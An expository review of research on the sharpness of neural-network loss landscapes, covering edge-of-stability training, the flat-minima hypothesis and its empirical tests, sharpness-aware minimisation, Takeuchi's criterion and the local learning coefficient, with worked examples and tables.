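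Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness usually does not stay below the limit throughout a successful training run. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples, so sampling noise could not obscure the result. Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10.

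With squared-error loss and a very small step size, the sharpness of this network rose almost continuously until the end of training. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the loss fell over long periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

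Lowering the step size mid-run from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness immediately rise again until it stopped near 300, so the step size had been holding it down. Similar behaviour occurred in convolutional networks, deep linear networks and a small transformer trained on text.

The most extreme figures come from VGG, a standard image network, on the full CIFAR-10 training set. When Cohen and colleagues followed the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. With a step size of 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, the network fitted the data in 329 steps. The same architecture and data can thus give very different values of sharpness depending on the step size, which practitioners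 often choose for speed.

Sharpening is stronger in narrow networks than in wide ones, and in deep networks than in shallow ones. It is also stronger on larger training sets, which makes it harder to interpret as a sign of overfitting, since more data normally reduces overfitting.

Sharpness behaves less regularly under SGD, which most practitioners use. With large batches it again rises to about 2/η. With smaller batches it stays lower and does not settle at a value anyone can calculate in advance. In one run with batches of eight examples, sharpness decreased for most of training.

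### How oscillations hold sharpness down

The quadratic calculation predicts divergence above the limit, so the explanation has to lie in how the curvature itself changes from place to place. Suppose that the weights swing around a central point w̄, and are currently a distance x from it along the steepest direction u. The gradient there is

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS u + ½x² ∇S(w̄),

where S is the sharpness and ∇S the direction in which it rises fastest. The second term causes the swings. It changes sign as the weights cross from one side to the other, so it averages out. The third has the same sign on both sides, because it contains x², and a step against it lowers the sharpness. When sharpness exceeds 2/η, the swings grow, the third term grows with them, and the sharpness drops. Below the limit the swings die down and the sharpness can rise again.

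The model with two weights shows this exactly. Its error is e = w₁w₂ − 1, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e². At a minimum the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the two squares are equal, so errors push the weights towards flatter minima. With η = 0.5, for example, the sharpness limit is 4. The minimum (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 4.25, so weights that start near it overshoot by more and more. This shrinks the difference between the squares, and the weights settle only at a minimum with a sharpness below 4.

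Neural networks end training with sharpness just below the limit of 2/η, whereas simple models often end well below it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves as networks do and proved that its final sharpness is close to 2/η.

Following every swing is difficult in a real network, because several eigenvalues can be at the limit at once and their swings affect one another. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average over the swings instead. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the averaged path obeys

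dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½ m(t) ∇S(w)],

where m(t) is the mean squared size of the swings. The sharpness neither rises above the limit nor falls away from it, and only one value of m(t) achieves this:

m(t) = 2 ⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so the numerator is positive when reducing the loss would increase the sharpness. With this value, the averaged path is the ordinary downhill path without the component that would change the sharpness.

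The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the formula correctly gave the size of the swings. The predicted weights stayed close to the real weights, while the ordinary downhill path drifted steadily away from them. The theory covers only full-batch training, and extending it to SGD is an open problem. It also takes progressive sharpening as given, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues write that nobody has explained why the sharpness of neural networks tends to rise.

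### Why sharpness can fall under cross-entropy

Despite progressive sharpening, sharpness often drops near the end of training with cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss that classifiers usually train on. Cohen and colleagues found this in 2021 and traced the drop to the formula for the loss.

In a classifier with two classes, the network produces a score z, which the logistic function turns into a probability p for the correct label. The second derivative of −log p with respect to the score is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The Hessian with respect to the weights is approximately

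H ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score on example i with respect to the weights. Curvature thus depends both on how strongly the scores respond to the weights and on how confident the network is.

Once a network classifies most training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by making all its scores larger, for instance by scaling up its last layer. Cohen and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and tracked the two factors separately. The response of the scores to the weights kept increasing until the end of training, but p(1 − p) fell enough to reduce sharpness.

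The same process can raise the test loss. For example, a network might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training example and on 90% of test examples, but only 0.1 on the remaining test examples. Multiplying its last layer by 2.09 would raise the 0.9 to 0.99 and lower the 0.1 to 0.01.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Test loss | 0.33 | 0.47 |
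| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| p(1 − p) on the training examples | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Curvature in the last layer, relative to before | 100% | 11% |
| Curvature in earlier layers, relative to before | 100% | 48% |

Curvature falls less in the earlier layers because larger weights in the last layer make the scores more sensitive to changes in those layers. The generalisation gap roughly doubles, from 0.22 to 0.46, while the network becomes flatter by every ordinary measure of curvature. Adaptive sharpness also fails to track the gap. By the same formula, it falls to 48% of its earlier value because it was designed to ignore only rescalings that leave the function unchanged, and this change alters the function.

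The curvature of the KL cost contains the same factor p(1 − p), so growing confidence can also widen a KL neighbourhood.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, cite earlier work by Granziol that reached a similar conclusion. Networks with large weights and a low cross-entropy loss can look deceptively flat, and networks trained with a penalty on large weights can be sharper yet generalise better than those trained without one. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate sharpness for networks trained on cross-entropy as if the loss were squared error. When a network fits its data exactly, the trace for squared error is the average squared length of the gradients gᵢ, with no factor for confidence.

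Sharpness can also fall earlier in training. In the run with batches of eight, it began to fall when training accuracy was only 66%, too early for high confidence to be the likely cause.

### Language models that train for longer

Calculating Hessian eigenvalues is rarely practical for large language models, so researchers usually add noise to the weights and measure how much performance drops. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using small models with 15 to 90 million parameters that they trained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They added Gaussian noise scaled to the spread of the initial weights and recorded the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

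A given amount of noise raised perplexity by steadily more as training lengthened, while the model's perplexity without noise fell. A fixed increase in loss adds less to a low perplexity than to a high one, so the increase in loss must have grown faster still. With enough noise, the model's perplexity first fell with longer training and then rose, and the rise began earlier when the noise was larger.

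Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, had much the same effect as noise. At a fixed learning rate (step size), fine-tuning did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They compared copies its developers had saved after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of training. The copy with more training was better before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a dataset of instructions, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They saw no such reversal in a model with 7 billion parameters trained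 on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, so the effect might appear only with longer training, but nobody has shown that it would.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because Springer and colleagues obtain the same behaviour in a mathematical model that cannot overfit. The model is a linear network with two layers, each a d × d matrix, trained on the true distribution rather than a finite sample. It learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s² but adds about 2dγ²s to the expected damage from noise, where γ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added damage is 0.5s. Learning a feature of strength 1 therefore reduces the loss by 1 and adds 0.5 in damage, so the disturbed network improves overall. For a feature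 of strength 0.2, the reduction is only 0.04 and the added damage is 0.1, so learning it makes the disturbed network worse even though the undisturbed one improves.

A second cause is the learning rate, η. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit 2/η. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that sharpness, measured with a noise test, rises during the pretraining of five language models, and attributes part of the rise to this reduction. The copies of OLMo-1B from different points in training had different learning rates, so the effects of the two causes can't be separated. Springer and colleagues removed that difference in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

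Sharpening also appears to continue at larger scales. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a measure that needs fewer than ten forward passes, and reports progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, which it describes as the first such evidence at that scale. The limit depends on the optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters trained with Muon, a recent alternative to Adam. The effective curvature settled near a boundary proportional to 1/η but below 2/η. A generalised sharpness adapted to the optimiser approached 2/η while the learning rate was constant.

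### Using the trend to detect overfitting

A rise in sharpness is therefore weak evidence of overfitting. Sharpness rises in language models that are still improving, and even in a linear network with no finite sample to overfit. A rise indicates that the weights have become more fragile, which matters for fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights to save memory.

A level sharpness curve is no more informative. Suppose two networks are trained by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01, one on true labels and the other on random ones. If both reach the edge of stability, both have a largest eigenvalue of about 200 while they remain there, although only the network trained on true labels generalises. The largest eigenvalue would therefore fail Zhang and colleagues' minimum test over that period. The trace could still differ between the networks, because the step size limits each eigenvalue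 but does not determine how many are large.

A fall in sharpness near the end of training on cross-entropy often means only that the network has become more confident, which can happen while the test loss gets worse. Measuring the average squared length of the gradients gᵢ alongside sharpness would help identify such cases. If sharpness falls while that average keeps rising, the network has not become less sensitive to its weights.

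Comparing networks after training, as Taleghani and colleagues did in their experiment with wrong labels, avoids some of these problems. For a fair comparison, the networks should be trained with the same step size and batch size, and should reach a similar training loss with similar confidence.

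## Whether sharpness predicts which networks generalise

According to the flat minima hypothesis, solutions whose loss changes little when their parameters are perturbed generalise better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions. In the strong version, sharpness and test error rise together across trained networks. In the weak version, the flattest networks generalise well, but sharp ones may too.

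### The shifted-copy argument

The usual justification for linking sharpness to generalisation is that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted slightly, because the two come from different samples. For a single weight w with training loss ½Sw², where S is the curvature, a shift of 0.1 gives a test loss of ½S × 0.01 at the training minimum. This is 0.005 for S = 1 and 0.5 for S = 100, so the gap between test and training loss is 100 times as large at the sharper minimum.

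Chen and colleagues point out that nothing justifies assuming the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways. It could instead be the training loss plus some other function of the weights. The gap between the two losses at a minimum is then the value of that function there, which can easily be larger at the flat minimum than at the sharp one.

The size of the shift can also depend on the curvature. Suppose the true loss is ½Sw² and the random choice of training sample adds a small linear term, gw. The training minimum is then at −g/S, and the gap between true and training loss there is g²/S. With g = 0.1, the gap is 0.01 for S = 1 and 0.0001 for S = 100, because the same slope moves the flatter minimum further.

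Sharpness has a firmer link to how a network responds to its inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to those weights. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that, in a network that fits its data under squared-error loss, low sharpness limits how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the training inputs. The limit also depends on the size of the weights and the inputs. They found the expected correlation in 181 pretrained vision transformers, and argue that sharpness measures this insensitivity, a form of compression, rather than generalisation itself. A new photograph is rarely a slightly altered training photograph, so a network can be insensitive to small changes in its training photographs and still misclassify a new one.

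### Comparisons from 2017 to 2023

Early evidence for the hypothesis came from experiments on batch size. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2017) found that networks trained with large batches performed worse on test data, and that this drop was correlated with sharper minima. But changing the batch size also affects other aspects of training, so the correlation alone does not show that sharpness caused the drop.

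Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks trained with many different settings. They scored each measure with a form of Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the study as showing a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation. Cheng and colleagues point to less impressive results for two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights. These scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ranked about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

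*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that this way of scoring can hide failures. For example, a measure might order networks correctly when the learning rate varies and backwards when the depth varies, but still have a good average score. The paper argued that a measure should have to work in all the settings.

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises later experiments by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian sometimes failed to predict generalisation. Higher learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation both lowered this eigenvalue, but with large batches they no longer improved generalisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch,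 improved generalisation without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers and larger datasets. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales the perturbation of each weight to that weight's size. They computed it with and without rescaling the network's outputs to remove the effect of confidence. In the table, a negative correlation means that flatter networks had higher test error.

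| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, number of epochs, augmentation and others | Not predictive on ImageNet, negative on sketches and other unusual images |
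| 50 copies of BERT (a language model) fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, mixing of training images, sharpness-aware minimisation | Strong among networks with the same augmentation and mixing, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version of the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | As for ResNet-18 | As low as −0.68 |

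The results support neither version of the hypothesis. The BERT comparison is particularly clear because the copies differed only in their random seeds. On one set of difficult sentences, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and sharpness did not predict which copies would do well.

Sharpness was more closely related to the learning rate than to generalisation. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, especially among those with the same augmentation and mixing. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch. In fine-tuning, however, it can overwrite useful features learned from a much larger dataset, so the flatter CLIP models did worse on unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and weight decay affect the noise in SGD much as the learning rate does. Studies that varied all of these may therefore have tested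 the same trend several times.

They also give an example in which the best definition of sharpness depends on the data. The example is a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness to the largest one. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½. The first model therefore has the lower average-case sharpness, and the second has the lower worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness is the better measure if only one input matters, and worst-case sharpness is better if all four matter equally.

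### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness can be useful in training even if it is a poor way to compare trained networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that point exactly would be too slow, so each step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
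2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, where the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations instead of one. The model w₁w₂x, trained to output 1 for an input of 1, shows how SAM leads to flatter minima. At the weights (2, 0.55) the output is 1.1 and the gradient is (0.055, 0.2). Small steps of ordinary gradient descent leave w₁² − w₂² almost unchanged, so training ends near the sharp minimum (2, 0.5). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves to about (2.03, 0.65), where the gradient is (0.20, 0.63). Compared with an ordinary step, a step with this gradient lowers the larger weight by more relative to the smaller one, which reduces w₁² − w₂². This difference also shrinks when the output is too low, so the weights drift towards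 the flattest minimum, (1, 1).

SAM often improves test accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without SAM, using the same ten sets of starting weights. SAM raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4%. Data augmentation alone raised it to 88.6%, and adding SAM to augmentation raised it to 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SAM added 2.6 points without augmentation and 0.8 points with it. Much of SAM's benefit therefore overlaps with that of augmentation.

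### Flattest solutions that do not generalise

If SAM worked only by reducing sharpness, it should fail wherever the flattest solutions generalise badly. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this on a task simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Their experiments used 100 training examples, each with a list of 30 numbers as input. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and ran SAM with one example per batch, which should lower the trace according to theory.

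| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (constant added to each unit's input) | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

These results fall into three cases: flatness guarantees generalisation and SAM succeeds, flatness does not guarantee it and SAM fails, and flatness does not guarantee it but SAM succeeds.

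A network with biases can memorise the examples without becoming any sharper. Each input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a plane can separate any corner from all the others. A hidden unit with a bias can make this separation, so it can respond to just one training example. With one such unit per training example, the network gives the correct answer for all 100 and outputs zero for every other input.

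To see why this network is as flat as possible, suppose that a single hidden unit responds to a given training example. If its activation is a and its output weight is v, then va must equal the label y. The squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights is v²‖x‖² + a², where ‖x‖ is the length of the input with an extra 1 added for the bias. The minimum of this expression is 2‖x‖|y|, which is reached when v and a are correctly balanced. When the network fits its data, the trace is a constant times the average of these squared gradients over the training examples, so the network's responses to other inputs cannot affect it.

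A correct solution can have exactly the same trace. It needs only four hidden units, one for each combination of signs in the first two numbers, so again one unit responds to each example. You therefore can't tell from the trace whether a network has learned the rule or is wrong on every new input.

In the experiments with biases, SAM found a much flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that network generalised far worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input separately, some of the flattest solutions still memorise the training data, yet SAM reached almost perfect test performance. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to the better solution, and Wen and colleagues do not know what. Their networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but one counterexample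 is enough to rule out a general law that the flattest solutions generalise.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish useful training penalties from quantities that explain generalisation, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. A quantity is a useful penalty if reducing it improves a network in a particular setting. It explains generalisation if lower values go with better generalisation across many trained networks. The size of the weights is often a useful penalty, since weight decay helps, but it can fail to explain generalisation because rescaling the layers changes it without changing the function the network computes. Likewise, SAM's success is evidence that it works as a training method, not that sharpness can rank networks by how well they generalise.

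### Pairing sharpness with complexity

The PAC-Bayes bound suggests why sharpness alone might not be enough to predict generalisation. If the random weights are centred on the trained weights w, the average training loss in the bound rises with sharpness. The bound also includes a KL penalty that depends on the size of the weights. This penalty is ‖w‖²/2σ² when the prior and the distribution of the random weights are Gaussians of equal width σ and the prior is centred on zero. A flat network with very large weights can therefore have a worse bound than a sharper network with small ones.

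Jiang and colleagues had combined the two quantities with fixed formulas, so their poor scores might reflect the formulas. Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing a formula. They predict only that if one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the fraction of such pairs for which the prediction is wrong. Four invented networks illustrate the calculation:

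| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

P is lower than Q, R and T in both sharpness and complexity, and Q and R are both lower than T, which makes five pairs. Q and R do not count as a pair because Q is less sharp but more complex than R. The prediction fails only for Q and T, where Q has the larger gap, so the failure rate is one in five, or 20%. Measures unrelated to generalisation would fail about 50% of the time.

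Cheng and colleagues trained image networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. This left 24 to 58 networks for each combination of architecture, optimiser and dataset. They tested four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The complexity measures included the parameter norm, which is the length of the weight vector, and the function norm, which measures the size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average score. Unlike the parameter norm, the function norm is the same for any two sets of weights that compute the same function.

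The scale of the perturbation mattered most. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, the ordinary trace paired with the parameter norm had a contradiction rate of 49.5%, no better than chance. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss under large perturbations cut the rate to 3.4%. These perturbations had a standard deviation half the size of each weight, far beyond the region that the Hessian describes. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue made much less difference.

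| Networks | Trace and parameter norm | Large-scale sharpness and parameter norm | Large-scale sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer, no layer normalisation | 24.5% | 39.5% | 12.8% |
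| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Six architectures pooled from two datasets | 41.0% | 30.7% | 2.7% |

The parameter norm became much less useful when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks of different architectures. This is expected, because the norm depends on how each architecture arranges its weights. The function norm remained useful, and the rate stayed at 6.6% even when they pooled networks trained with two different optimisers.

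The measures did not explain how well WideResNets without batch normalisation generalised. The best of the 16 pairs of measures had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the function norm alone, which put 29.1% of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such networks require better measures or a third factor.

Part of the improvement from using two measures comes from leaving out the pairs on which they disagree. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, large-scale sharpness alone puts 19.1% of all pairs in the wrong order, and the parameter norm alone 36.4%. If their errors were independent, the two measures would disagree on about 42% of pairs and both be wrong on about 12% of the rest. The observed error rate on pairs where they agree is only 3.4%, so the measures do complement each other, but using them together gives no prediction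 for many pairs.

Confidence may also partly explain why the function norm predicts generalisation well. Cheng and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap between test and training loss, which nearly equals the test loss when the training loss is below 0.01. Scaling up a network's output scores raises its function norm in proportion and can widen this gap without changing any predicted class. The function norm might therefore predict overconfidence better than it predicts accuracy.

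These results conflict less with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues than they seem to. The older study focused on test error and varied augmentation, but it also found strong correlations among ResNets trained with the same augmentation. Cheng and colleagues varied only the four settings that, according to the older study, reflect much the same trend. A direct test would apply the two-factor method to networks that differ in augmentation and measure their test error.

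### Regularised networks that are sharper

Mason-Williams and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, though with sharpness alone. They trained networks from matching starting weights, with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. Two of their measures are designed to ignore the rescaling of layers. Relative Flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced, combines the curvature of the final layer with its weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper networks. The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies the weights by the gradient of the loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both measures rose with test accuracy:

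| Training method | Test accuracy | Relative Flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The least regularised network was the flattest and the least accurate. The regularised networks also tended to perform better on corrupted images and to have confidence that matched their accuracy more closely. SAM made networks sharper by both measures here, although it is designed to reduce sharpness. The pattern was similar for other architectures, but on TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, SAM sometimes produced flatter networks.

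Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good solution may need to be complex. They trained networks on a simple task, separating two circles of points, one inside the other. Networks trained on circles that were closer together were sharper, though all of them still classified every test point correctly. Networks trained on random labels were sharper still, by orders of magnitude on one measure. High sharpness can therefore result from a narrow but correct boundary as well as from memorisation.

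Differences in fit may explain much of the result on CIFAR-10. Judging by the reported accuracies, the unregularised network classified every training image correctly, while the network trained with augmentation and SAM misclassified about 2%. The unregularised network was also the most overconfident on test data, and under cross-entropy, confidence alone can make a network look flat. Confidence may also affect measured sharpness when the circles are closer together, because the network has less room to become confident.

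The account is also hard to test because it includes no separate measure of complexity for large networks. If sharpness is the only evidence that a network's function is complex, a sharp network that generalises well will always seem to confirm the account.

Whether flatter networks generalise better also depends on which networks are compared. In a set of 240 trained networks, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Taleghani and colleagues' augmentation experiment had already shown that a trend within groups can reverse when the groups are compared with each other. Similarly, networks trained on larger datasets are often sharper and yet generalise better.

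### Curvature and gradient noise

Takeuchi's information criterion, a statistical formula from 1976, combines curvature with a different second factor. It extends the earlier calculation, in which a slope g added by the training sample produced a gap of g²/S. With many weights and n training examples, the expected gap is approximately

(1/n) Tr(H⁻¹C),

where H is the Hessian and C is the average, over examples, of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose. C measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Naganuma and colleagues leave out the factor 1/n, which makes no difference when comparing networks trained on the same amount of data.

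The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, so for a given amount of gradient noise, a flatter direction contributes more to the gap, which is the opposite of what the flat minima hypothesis predicts. In practice, the gradient noise covariance C tends to change along with the Hessian H. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the two matrices are equal, the curvature cancels out, and each of the N parameters adds 1/n to the gap. For a network with 33 parameters per training image, this would give an absurd gap of 33 nats. The classical formula depends on assumptions that most overparameterised networks violate, including a single best solution and a Hessian that can be inverted.

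Naganuma and colleagues argue that the assumptions hold approximately in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training and it behaves almost like a linear model. They trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures on four datasets, and used the number of parameters per training example as a rough guide to how close each network was to this regime.

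Even for a small ResNet with eight layers, the exact calculation would need about 200 terabytes of memory, so they kept only the diagonals of the two matrices or divided the trace of C by the trace of H. In networks small enough for an exact calculation, the approximate estimates were often in the same order as the exact ones, though not in every architecture.

The criterion correlated well with the generalisation gap in networks close to the NTK regime. The correlation was strongest in linear networks and weaker in VGG-16 and the small ResNet. On the larger tasks, neither the trace of H nor the trace of C alone correlated with the gap. Far from the NTK regime, the criterion's correlation with the gap disappeared in a small two-layer network and reversed in a three-layer one, even when Naganuma and colleagues calculated the criterion exactly.

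This limits its use for detecting overfitting. Naganuma and colleagues estimated the correction from validation data, so the method still needs held-out examples. They also left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which are standard in practice but can move a network away from the NTK regime. In one search for good training settings, the criterion kept the best candidate, while validation loss led to the third best, but they tried this with only one architecture and one dataset.

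Outside the NTK regime, networks learn new features as they train, and many different weight settings can give the same function. The Hessian then has directions with zero curvature, so the formula divides by zero. Naganuma and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the eigenvalues or by using the ratio of traces. They acknowledge that a criterion from singular learning theory, which was developed for such models, would be better founded. But it requires sampling many plausible sets of weights, which they think would take too much computation for large networks.

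## The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from the early 2000s, covers models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Naganuma and colleagues considered it a better foundation than Takeuchi's criterion. Watanabe measures complexity by how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted his measure to the region of parameter space around a single trained network.

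### Where Hessian-based measures break down

The volume formula for a quadratic loss contains the determinant of the Hessian H, so researchers have used log det H as a measure of complexity. Lau and colleagues call this measure ill-defined for neural networks, because a single flat direction makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

Leaving out the zero eigenvalues works only if the loss is constant in those directions. A zero eigenvalue shows only that the loss has no quadratic term in that direction. For example, the Hessian of the loss w₁²w₂² at (0, 0) is all zeros, as it would be for a constant loss. Yet the loss stays at zero only along the two axes, and it rises as the fourth power of the distance along the diagonal w₁ = w₂. This shape determines how much volume has low loss, but the Hessian contains no information about it.

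### The definition

Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss L, the average over the distribution from which the data come. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes λ more bits.

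At an ordinary quadratic minimum with N parameters, the volume is proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. (Papers usually write d instead of N.) If the loss is constant along k directions and quadratic in the rest, λ = (N − k)/2. More complicated shapes can reduce λ further.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the disc has a radius of 0.01 and an area of about 0.0003.

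For w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1 in each weight, the condition is |w₁w₂| < 0.01. In the quarter where both weights are positive, w₂ can take any value while w₁ is below 0.01, which gives an area of 0.01. For larger w₁, it must stay below 0.01/w₁, which adds 0.01 × ln 100, or 0.046. The four quarters together have an area of 0.22. In general the area is

4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε),

and the second term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

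| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.22 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000003 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000003 | 0.0041 |

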